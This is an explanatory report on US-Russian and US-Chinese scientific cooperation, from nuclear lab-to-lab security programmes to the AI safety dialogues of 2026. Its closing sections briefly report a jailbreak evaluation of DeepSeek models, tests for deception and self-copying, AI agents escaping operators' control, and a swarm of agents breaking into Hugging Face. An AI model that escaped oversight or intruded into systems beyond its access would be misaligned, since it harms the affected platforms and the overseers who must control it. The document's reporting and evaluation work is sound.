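Russian law barred Americans from the most sensitive buildings, but the American government needed to know that its money was buying working security systems there. In 1995 the laboratories worked out a solution they called "assurances". Russian officials would certify the work in writing, Russian institutes would report on it, and the Americans would receive photographs and videotape of the installed equipment in use. The scientists adapted these measures to each site.

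The method was weaker than an inspection, since someone could stage a photograph. But Russia had little reason to cheat, because the equipment protected its own uranium and plutonium from thieves. The laboratories used assurances at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70. In the winter of 1997–98, the two governments agreed in writing to extend them to the four plants where Russia assembled and dismantled warheads.

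The American side then abandoned the arrangement. Energy department officials had merged the two programmes in 1997 and taken control from the laboratories. Hecker told Talmadge that within about two years the laboratories had gone from being "the brains of the program" to "the hands". In 1998 the department wrote standard rules without consulting the Russians and applied them to projects already under way. The following year it refused to sign new contracts at the two weapons laboratories and the four warhead plants unless Americans could enter the buildings. In October 1999 the two governments signed another agreement accepting assurances, but the department did not honour that one either.

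The officials had reasons for taking over. The laboratories had chosen projects building by building, without ranking the risks overall, and some projects did more to build friendships than to protect uranium. Some American scientists also promoted their own laboratories' products. As spending grew, officials feared that one critical audit could turn Congress against the whole programme.

Control was tightening in Russia too. While the laboratories were in charge, Russian scientists had involved the security service, the FSB, early in the planning, so it had less reason to block a project later. The new system left the FSB out until after governments had negotiated. Mikhailov resigned in 1998, and Vladimir Putin became head of the FSB the same year. More former FSB officers then took senior posts in the atomic energy ministry, Russian newspapers published stories about American spies at nuclear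 sites, and visitors began to wait six weeks for a visa.

Talmadge blames the decline mainly on officials in both capitals who pushed the scientists aside. Much of the evidence comes from interviews, and laboratory scientists had an interest in blaming officials. But a separate project to protect the Russian navy's nuclear fuel supports the explanation, because laboratories kept running it and it continued to work well through the same years. The explanation is still incomplete, because the Russian state was growing stronger and would probably have reasserted control over its weapons sites whatever the Americans did.

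By early 2005, after 13 years and more than $1 billion, the two countries had adequately secured less than half of the vulnerable material. Progress sped up after Putin and President George W. Bush renewed their commitment at Bratislava that February, and most of the planned installations were complete within a few years.

Contact between the weapons laboratories ended with the Ukraine crisis of February 2014, when both governments stopped authorising meetings. Hecker describes a stalemate in which Washington still wanted joint security work but would not approve work on science and nuclear energy, while Moscow wanted the science and energy work but no longer wanted help guarding its own sites.

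Hecker concludes that none of the West's fears came true. He says Russia had no serious nuclear accident and lost very little material, nobody stole or sold a weapon, and neither country compromised its secrets. But he helped found the programme, and nobody can show how much material thieves would have taken without it. His claim about secrets is plausible for the materials work, because a fence, a radiation detector and an inventory reveal much less about a warhead than a lock built into one.

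### Paying weapons scientists to do civilian research

Governments also tried to keep Soviet weapons experts from leaving for countries that wanted a bomb. In February 1992 James Baker, the US secretary of state, visited a closed weapons laboratory. A reporter who was there recalled on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) that the laboratory's scientists gave Baker a list of products they could make if they had investors, including artificial diamonds and fibre optics. About three days later, Baker and President Boris Yeltsin announced the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC).

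The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed the agreement later that year. According to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*, it took effect only provisionally, in March 1994, while the founders waited for the Russian parliament to ratify it. Weapons scientists proposed civilian projects to the centre, in Moscow, which found governments to pay for them.

The National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013) reports that the centre had spent more than $860 million since 1994 on about 2,760 projects, with some 74,000 participants at more than 900 institutions. That is roughly $310,000 and 27 people per project. Just over a quarter of the money went to the life sciences, whose participants included more than 7,000 experts in Russia.

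These figures measure activity rather than success. According to the National Academies, GAO judged in 1995 that the centre had made a good start, but noted that the grants often paid for only part of a scientist's time. Most recipients still worked at weapons institutes, so the same person could work on both a civilian project and a missile. The centre's main purpose, however, was to keep scientists from working for other countries, and those with enough money to stay in Russia were less likely to do so.

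In August 2010 a presidential decree announced Russia's withdrawal from the ISTC agreement. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that Russia's economy had grown quickly and that its officials had come to regard the centre as obsolete. *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*, an article on the website WMD Junction, also linked the decision to the declining political influence of Russian scientists. The Moscow office closed after 15 July 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan (ISTC, *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*).

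### Help between unequal partners

Both programmes depended on Russia's weakness and on American money. Visitors from the National Academies repeatedly heard an estimate that a mid-level researcher at a Russian institute earned about $100 a month in the 1990s. A modest foreign grant could therefore keep a research group together. Talmadge adds that in 1992 and 1993 the Russian state was too disorganised to supervise its laboratories closely, so Mikhailov could approve visits that a stronger government would have discussed for years.

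Russia accepted much foreign advice under these conditions but became less willing as it recovered. China's government has enough money and can control its laboratories, so the United States cannot expect to buy similar access. Some of the working methods depend less on one partner being poor. Assurances protected Russian secrets by design, and early consultation with the FSB would have been useful in any country with a powerful security service.

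### How much leaked through open science?

American officials had been arguing since the 1970s about what the Soviet Union gained from scientific contacts. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared Soviet intelligence to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner" and included universities among its easy targets. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the National Academies report by Dale Corson's panel, concluded that universities had leaked very little.

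The best available estimate came from Admiral Bobby Inman, deputy director of the CIA. In *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman* (1982), he testified that Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70 per cent of the militarily useful technology the Soviet Union had acquired from the West. Most of the rest came from legal purchases and open publications. Direct exchanges between scientists and students supplied "only a small percentage". Inman's agency wanted tighter controls, so he had little reason to understate the share from exchanges.

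Six panel members with the highest security clearances also questioned the intelligence agencies. Their *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) reported that every serious loss the agencies had traced had happened outside universities and open exchange. Some Soviet visitors had evaded travel restrictions or, in one or two cases, done illegal intelligence work, but the subpanel could not link any of these cases to a Soviet weapon. It also found that some intelligence officers considered long hours in the library suspicious, a standard that would have made most American researchers suspects.

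This evidence had gaps. The government committee responsible for tracking the losses had received that task only in late 1981. To prove harm, analysts would have had to trace information from an American laboratory into a particular Soviet weapon, which they could rarely do for any source. The low figure also reflects screening, without which more might have leaked. Officials formally reviewed about 7 per cent of the proposed exchange programmes that they screened and judged that a third of those, or about one programme in 40, posed a significant problem. They usually changed the visitor's programme instead of refusing the visit.

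The National Academies panel reported that intelligence officials worried most about know-how, which a visitor picks up by taking part in research for months. A published paper conveys much less of it. Ding thinks partners need this same tacit knowledge to share a complex safety method, so the closest cooperation is both the most useful and the most likely to leak secrets. AI safety research faces a similar problem.

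Corson's panel recommended leaving university research entirely open unless it involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

- The technology is developing fast, and basic science reaches applications quickly.
- It has direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
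- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Even then, the government should classify only work that would demonstrably lead to military products soon. For the narrow range of cases in between, the panel suggested two limits. The government could exclude citizens of certain countries from the research project, but not from the campus or its classes. It could also have 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel also wanted to drastically cut an official list of critical technologies, which had reached about 700 pages and was too long to show what mattered. It preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy", because the controls that slowed Soviet scientists would slow American ones too.

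According to the National Academies, the recommendations influenced a 1985 presidential directive that made classification the normal way to restrict federally funded fundamental research and left the rest open. Recent American rules depend more on who the foreign partner is than on the subject of the research. According to the AAU, an association of research universities, a defence law for the 2025 fiscal year bars Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with institutions on a government list. Blevins (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, includes closer scrutiny of selected fields, such as quantum research, among Congress's options. That would be closer to what Corson's panel had in mind.

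## How has joint science between the United States and China fared?

Soviet scientists came to American laboratories in small numbers, and officials in both countries controlled who travelled. Far more Chinese scientists came, and most studied or worked at universities without belonging to any official joint project. The United States and China made this possible on 31 January 1979, a few weeks after establishing diplomatic relations, when President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed an agreement on cooperation in science and technology. The agreement's current term runs until August 2029, but it covers much less than it once did.

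### An umbrella agreement and its narrowing

The agreement sets general rules and leaves agencies to sign their own arrangements under it, without committing either government to any particular project. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) estimates that there are about 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements, on subjects from agriculture to nuclear fusion. A joint commission, led by the White House science office and China's science ministry, is supposed to meet every year.

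Some of this work has been useful. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the cooperation with a long-running study that helped prevent millions of birth defects. The study showed that women who take folic acid around the time of conception are much less likely to have babies with spina bifida and similar conditions. American and Chinese scientists also track influenza together, which improves the seasonal vaccine.

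Critics say that China has been an unreliable partner and has gained more than the United States. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that China withheld influenza strains the United States needed for vaccines, and that in 2019 it cut off access to American-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan. In 2017, US patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents that came out of projects under the US-China Science and Technology Agreement and brought the United States no commercial benefit. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) supports the agreement but also says China has probably gained more so far. It argues, however, that the United States now has more to learn because China leads in several fields.

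The governments usually renewed the agreement every five years. In August 2023 they extended it by only six months, did so again in February 2024, and let it lapse that August while they negotiated. On 13 December 2024 they signed a five-year extension, effective from 27 August 2024, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024).

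*US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that the new text covers only basic research and excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies. The US government's list of such technologies, published in February 2024, includes AI and techniques for making it safer. If the exclusion follows that list, a joint body for AI safety research would need a separate agreement.

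CSIS describes three other changes, all of which Washington wanted. The agreement no longer extends to universities and other non-governmental partners. Under its terms, neither government should detain or intimidate visiting researchers or stop them from leaving the country. An annex also sets out how agencies can exchange data on equal terms. But cooperation between the two governments was still "highly constrained" in 2025, and without new projects the agreement could end up having little practical effect.

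### The nuclear weapons laboratories make contact

The most sensitive cooperation took place outside the 1979 agreement's usual subjects. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces it to July 1978, when a Chinese delegation visited Los Alamos. One of the visitors, the physicist Yang Fujia, had ties to China's nuclear weapons programme that few Americans knew about. In 1982 he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit the Lop Nur test site. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock, because his former colleagues wanted to know how the ground there carried seismic waves.

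The Chinese asked Agnew for help with permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. US energy officials refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it. Jeffrey Ding attributes the later refusal, in the 1990s, to the locks' complexity and a lack of trust.

Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, visited China in March and October 1994, hoping to repeat what his laboratory was doing in Russia. At a civilian nuclear institute near Beijing, he found security lax or non-existent. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads, wanted to work with the Americans on basic physics and computing. On 7 October, the week he visited, the academy tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur without telling him.

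The US State Department approved a much narrower programme, limited at first to arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The directors of the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, proposed it in January 1995, and the Chinese academy accepted. Each country paid its own costs, whereas the United States paid for most of the work in Russia. At its peak the programme employed the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory.

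*The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999) describes how the American government guarded against leaks. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments, the arms control agency and the White House approved every topic in advance. The US embassy in Beijing could refuse any visit. Counterintelligence officers checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors, briefed American travellers before each trip and questioned them afterwards. The Americans brought their own interpreters, travelled as a group and spoke English even if they knew Chinese. Chinese visitors toured unclassified areas with escorts, and the only restricted place they could enter was the laboratory director's office, as a courtesy.

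Hecker thought these controls defeated part of the purpose. His laboratory had to drop the scientific projects it had discussed in October 1994 and lost the close contacts it had built with Chinese weapons scientists. In Russia the laboratories had led at first and officials had taken over later, but in China officials were in charge from the beginning.

### What the laboratories did together

The main project was a demonstration of how to guard and keep track of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998), written shortly before the event by the manager of Sandia's China programmes, describes the plan. The two sides would equip a vault-like room at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian institute near Beijing. The Chinese supplied the nuclear material and the instruments that measure it without opening its containers.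 The Americans supplied intrusion sensors, a display for controlling entry and alarms, and accounting software. Scientists from both countries worked together on the specifications, then opened the demonstration to Chinese officials and plant managers on 21 July 1998. They also published a bilingual primer on the methods.

Other projects were smaller. In August 1997 American scientists held a workshop in Beijing on how weapons laboratories advise their government about nuclear exports. Eighteen Chinese scientists travelled 28 hours from the academy's main site in Sichuan to attend. The Chinese government issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week, and a representative of the academy said the academy should have a similar advisory role. Another group compared computer models that use air measurements to trace a release to its source, a method useful for detecting secret nuclear tests.

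In 1996 the Americans proposed recording mine blasts in both countries so that seismologists could learn to distinguish them from nuclear tests. According to Prindle, the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's tests, declined because it feared the records would help outsiders calculate the size of past explosions. The fear was reasonable, because American estimates of the size of Soviet tests had improved once seismologists knew how the rock at Semipalatinsk carried seismic waves. By late 1998 the programme's joint steering committee had nevertheless added seismic work with the same institute to its plans.

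### The Cox Committee's espionage charges

In June 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Republican congressman Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. In October the committee widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA a document with classified details of the W-88, a warhead carried on American submarines. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. It finished its secret report in January 1999 and published a censored version in May.

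The Cox committee's case against the laboratory exchange was more limited. In passages quoted in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999), the committee argued that visits let Chinese scientists meet Americans outside official sessions, which helped China choose whom to target for secrets. It also complained that the US government had never properly weighed the risks of such exchanges against their benefits.

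Johnston and colleagues criticize the committee for spending only its last two months on nuclear weapons. They note that the subject took up 35 of the published report's roughly 900 pages and 13 of its 1,886 references. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, the physicist Panofsky wrote that the committee presented no evidence that laboratory visits or exchanges had lost any classified information. He added that it ignored what Americans learned in return. The omission was considerable because three of the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in 1990 were connected with intelligence work.

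These critics were not neutral, since Di Capua handled Chinese affairs at Livermore and Panofsky had worked with Chinese physicists for decades. A better source is a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the head of American intelligence. According to Hecker, it found that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, and that this had probably sped up its weapons development. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It could not determine how much of China's knowledge came from spying, contacts with scientists, publications or its own research. The Cox Committee therefore failed to show that the exchange had leaked secrets, although nobody has ruled out a leak.

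The panel also recommended assessing the laboratory contacts separately and noted that they might benefit safety, but by then few people in Washington were paying attention. In March 1999 the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos, and the laboratory dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist. Prosecutors never charged Lee with spying. They held him in solitary confinement until he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him.

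The Chinese institutes had started cancelling joint work in February. The Northwest Institute said the seismic project would have to wait for a better time, and a senior Chinese diplomat withdrew from a meeting at Sandia because having a Chinese official there would inflame passions. China then broke off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. The American safeguards were designed to protect secrets, and no one has shown that they failed. But they gave the programme very little political protection once the public believed China had stolen secrets from the same laboratories.

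### One word blocks a revival

In 2004, weapons scientists in both countries wanted to resume working together. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons laboratories, asked the American government for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, the head of the US nuclear weapons agency, could get his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Hecker learned that Qian's reasons for insisting were partly personal. Many Chinese people had believed the Cox Committee, and some treated the country's leading weapons scientists as thieves who had copied American work.

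Civilian institutes resumed cooperation after the political crisis that ended the weapons laboratories' exchange. *Technical Cooperation in U.S.–China Relations* (Pregenzer, 2011) describes a second demonstration of nuclear security in Beijing in 2005 and better protection for radioactive sources near the 2008 Olympic venues. In January 2011 the two governments agreed to build a nuclear security training centre in Beijing, which opened in 2016. Hecker believes this cooperation improved security at every Chinese nuclear site. But he admits that Americans lost direct contact with the weapons sites after 1999, so his claim is much better supported for civilian sites.

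China's weapons scientists also began working with Russian weapons laboratories in 1992, and a letter from the Chinese academy shows that the cooperation was still going on in 2020.

### The Clean Energy Research Center

The US-China Clean Energy Research Center (CERC) was a more public attempt at joint research. The US Department of Energy and China's science ministry established it in November 2009. Each country was to pay half of the center's $150 million budget, according to the blog Core Sector Communique (2011). CERC consisted of three consortia of universities, government laboratories and companies, each with an American and a Chinese team, and had no shared building. West Virginia University led the American work on cleaner coal, the University of Michigan on vehicles, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory on efficient buildings.

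Companies would not bring their best ideas without rules on who owned them, so the partners negotiated a Technology Management Plan for each consortium. Officials signed the plans in September 2011. CERC's *Intellectual Property* explains that the plans protected what each partner already owned and provided for agreement on who would own new inventions. Both ministries endorsed the plans so that partners could legally enforce them.

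Lewis (2014) found in *Managing intellectual property rights in cross-border clean energy collaboration* that CERC's researchers were producing new inventions, but very few came from Americans and Chinese working together. Much of CERC was therefore parallel research with shared results. Many participants said CERC's intellectual property plan had eased their worries about ownership, though few had tested it. In *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), GAO, Congress's auditor, also found that the two countries' clean energy programmes had produced some results, but said their managers needed to measure performance better.

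CERC eventually involved more than 1,000 people, and officials in both countries praised it. Some American companies complained that it helped China become a stronger competitor, especially in electric vehicles. Lewis's finding that the teams created so little together is some evidence against this, but partners can also pass on know-how that never appears in a patent. CERC's second five-year term ended around 2020, after two years of trade conflict. The governments did not renew it, perhaps because relations were poor, because American companies objected, or because the first Trump administration had little interest in climate policy. The available evidence does not show which reason mattered most.

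### American and Chinese legal limits

Any new joint body would have to work within laws that did not exist when the 1979 agreement was signed. These are some of the most important:

| Rule | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| US funding law, since 2011 | Direct cooperation with China by NASA or the White House science office |
| US export controls | Giving controlled technology to Chinese partners, including Chinese citizens in the United States |
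| US visa proclamation, 2020 | Graduate students and researchers linked to institutions that support China's military |
| US Justice Department data rule, 2025 | Transfers to China of large sets of Americans' health, genetic or location data |
| China's Data Security Law, 2021 | Sending data abroad that officials consider important to national security |
| China's counter-espionage law, as revised in 2023 | Sharing documents and data related to national security, even if they are not classified |

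The 2011 law allows exceptions if NASA certifies to Congress that an activity will not transfer sensitive technology. In 2023 NASA used this procedure to let American scientists apply for Moon rock that a Chinese spacecraft had brought back. But in September 2025 the agency barred Chinese citizens with US visas from its buildings and networks. The law also covers the White House science office, which is responsible for the American side of the 1979 agreement.

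The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, discouraged cooperation without banning it. The department set out to prosecute economic spying, but several cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese funding or positions, and some collapsed. When it closed the programme, the department acknowledged a perception that it treated people with ties to China more harshly. CSIS reports that joint US-Chinese publications have fallen in number since 2018, while joint work between China and the European Union has kept growing. The pandemic cannot easily explain that difference, because it disrupted European travel too.

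The United States tightened its restrictions again in 2025. The State Department threatened to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, and the National Institutes of Health told American researchers not to pass its grant money to any foreign partner. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit American research. Hecker thinks it sounds alarmingly like the Cox report.

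Published research is largely exempt from US export controls, so a joint body that published everything would avoid many problems. Sharing unpublished models, code or test results would be harder.

Chinese restrictions are less predictable, because officials have wide discretion over what counts as important data or a matter of national security. China also requires licences to export some AI techniques. Foreign researchers worry that Chinese authorities could prevent them from leaving, which is why the Americans wanted the new clause in the 1979 agreement. Hecker writes that after 2013, Chinese nuclear experts found it so hard to travel abroad that most of their seminars with Stanford University had to take place in China.

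### Common but politically exposed

At the height of the US-Soviet academy exchange in the mid-1970s, each country hosted only about 14 visitors from the other at a time. In 2023 there were 124,350 Chinese graduate students in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service. By 2015 American scientists were writing more papers with Chinese colleagues than with those of any other country. Most of this cooperation needed no decision by either government, so it does not stop when an official agreement lapses.

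The same ties make cooperation easier to attack. Chinese companies compete with American ones in cars, batteries and AI, so a project on efficient engines can look like help for a commercial rival. The Soviet Union sold almost nothing that competed with American products, and critics of joint science worried mainly about weapons. Suspicion also falls on many more people than it did during the Cold War. The China Initiative affected scientists of Chinese origin who had spent their careers in American universities, and CSIS cites several studies suggesting that such investigations reduced American scientific output.

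Student exchange is also lopsided. Only 469 American students were reported in China in 2023, so relatively few Americans gain first-hand knowledge of Chinese laboratories. The United States could complain that it taught Soviet scientists more than it learned from them. That complaint is weaker with China, whose research is now among the world's best, but Americans can benefit fully only if they can visit Chinese laboratories and use their data.

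China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a recent graduate's runner-up entry in an annual essay contest, argues that private AI dialogues have survived recent tensions partly because foundations pay for them. Official climate cooperation, by contrast, shrank when American leaders stopped supporting it. Private money also helped IIASA's American membership survive the loss of government funding in 1983. But private money would not exempt a joint AI laboratory from export controls or data laws, and its staff would need permission to exchange many things that dialogue participants can avoid discussing.

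## What do the United States and China already do together on AI safety?

American and Chinese researchers write AI papers together, and experts from both countries have met privately since 2019. Their governments have talked about AI risks much less often. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 and not again until September 2026, when the two governments announced the SI Dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. By early December 2026 neither government had announced any joint technical work.

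### Papers with authors in both countries

American and Chinese researchers can write papers together without an agreement between their governments. Stanford University's AI Index found that the number of joint American and Chinese AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only about 2 per cent in 2021. WIRED examined 5,290 papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and found that 141 (2.7 per cent) had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. The year before, the figure was 134 out of 4,497 (3 per cent).

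These counts cover all AI research, of which safety is a small part. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory counted about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022. About 40 per cent had an American author and 12 per cent a Chinese one. Even if Americans had co-written every Chinese article, those articles would make up less than a third of the American total, and the true share was probably far lower. Chinese safety research has grown quickly since 2022, so the share may be different now.

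Scientists from both countries have also assessed the risks together. In May 2024, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and others published a paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which some Chinese policy experts rely on. A May 2026 essay by one of China's oldest foreign policy institutes cited the report as evidence that AI capabilities were advancing rapidly, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China.

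### Private dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists and policy experts, mostly from China, North America and Europe. They met in England in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025, and published a statement each time. In Beijing they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was that a system should not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Shanghai they asked developers to show that their systems were safe before releasing them.

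It is hard to tell whether these statements led developers to change anything. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework that also sets red lines for dangerous capabilities. The dialogues may have influenced it, but several Western companies had already published similar thresholds.

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a separate series of meetings since 2019, mainly on AI and international security. Its most tangible product is a bilingual glossary of AI terms, first released in 2024, which is useful because Chinese has one word for both safety and security. Participants also discussed limits on AI in nuclear command years before their presidents made a statement about it. As with Pugwash and missile defence, it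 is difficult to tell how much the meetings influenced the governments and how much the governments acted for their own reasons.

A recurring concern on the Chinese side of these exchanges, raised by Tsinghua CISS, is that governments that distrust each other could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. In May 2026 CISS's deputy director, Xiao Qian, called a sweeping US-China framework "unrealistic" and instead suggested technical exchanges on evaluation and joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. That October, Brookings held a discussion on practical ways to run the official dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

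### Government testers and their Chinese counterparts

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and its tasks include assessing rival countries' AI systems.

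China has no single equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which presented itself to foreign governments in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, Peking University and Shanghai AI Lab. It represents China in discussions abroad, while its members do the research and testing. So an American official who wanted to compare test methods would have to deal with a member as well as the association.

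Testers in each country already examine the other's models, but they do so separately. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. When testers used a common trick to get round the safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the findings to warn against relying on foreign AI. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab tested Chinese and American models for dangers such as hacking, help with biological weapons, deception and self-copying. It found that none had crossed its red lines, though many had reached its early-warning level for persuading and manipulating people.

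Neither evaluation needed the other country's consent. CAISI could download DeepSeek's open-weight models and run them on its own computers. Chinese testers usually have to reach closed American models through the developers' online services, which several of these companies block in China. Americans can therefore study Chinese models more closely than Chinese testers can study American ones, so Chinese testers have more to gain from an exchange.

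American and British testers also belong to an international network of government institutes, which began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its other founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. In December 2025 the network adopted a new name that emphasises measurement and evaluation. China was not a founding member, so Chinese institutes see only what the network publishes about its joint testing exercises.

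### Official talks before 2026

Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain in November 2023. The signatories, 28 countries and the European Union, recognised that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to work together on the risks. They did not commit to any particular test or limit.

That same month Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the Chinese government's website, the delegations discussed AI's risks, economic benefits and global governance, and the Chinese side argued that the United Nations should be the main forum. China-US Focus reported that the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, as observers had expected.

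The two delegations came for different reasons. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team and treated the meeting as a specialised channel for managing risk. Chinese officials saw it more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks. The Soviet and American governments also had different purposes in mind when they sent their nuclear test experts to Geneva in 1958. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) use the stalled 2024 talks to argue that each country should send both senior officials and real technical experts.

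On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *AI Safety in China* credits the Geneva talks with producing this statement, which is plausible but hard to check. The statement included no method of verification, and the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

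President Donald Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold "dialogue between the two governments" on AI. The spokesperson said the countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance, but gave no agenda, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

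Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who ranked "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, described a narrower purpose for the talks. He said they would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, such as terrorists or criminals. A serious effort to do that would have to address the many open-weight models that China's leading companies release, while a general discussion of governance could avoid the subject.

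Chinese experts broadly welcomed the talks but attached conditions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to exchange incident reports and methods for evaluating models, but said China would not accept "being folded passively" into American rules for assessing risk. She also warned against using AI security as a pretext to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start.

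### What the governments agreed in September

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September for trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contained one sentence on AI. Four days later China's Commerce Ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The state broadcaster, China Central Television, identified He and Bessent as the lead officials.

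Economic officials had thus taken over a subject that diplomats and security officials handled in 2024. This gives the AI dialogue powerful sponsors who meet often, but it also ties the dialogue to the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027 unless the governments extend it. If the trade talks broke down, the AI talks would lose the meetings where they have taken place so far.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. The American text appears in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) and the full Chinese one in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). They match almost word for word, except in these places:

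| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text never uses the term. Many researchers reserve it for a future system far more capable than any human. The Trump administration uses it for AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same incidents. A later administration that took the term literally could claim that the channel covers almost no AI that exists today.

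The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The two militaries agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication. Wang Zichen of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make relations depend less on the two presidents.

### What would trigger an alert?

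Neither government has said publicly what the two countries already do together on AI safety. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed a system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. In a television interview, he gave examples of the risks, including AI agents that escape their operators' control and hackers who do not work for any state. He called the system an emergency hotline, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's report on the interview.

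In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Bessent said OpenAI's managers were responsible. If a similar swarm got into a Chinese network, the two governments would have a lot to settle. American officials would first have to learn of it from the company, then decide whether it was serious enough to report and how much to reveal about the model. Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident.

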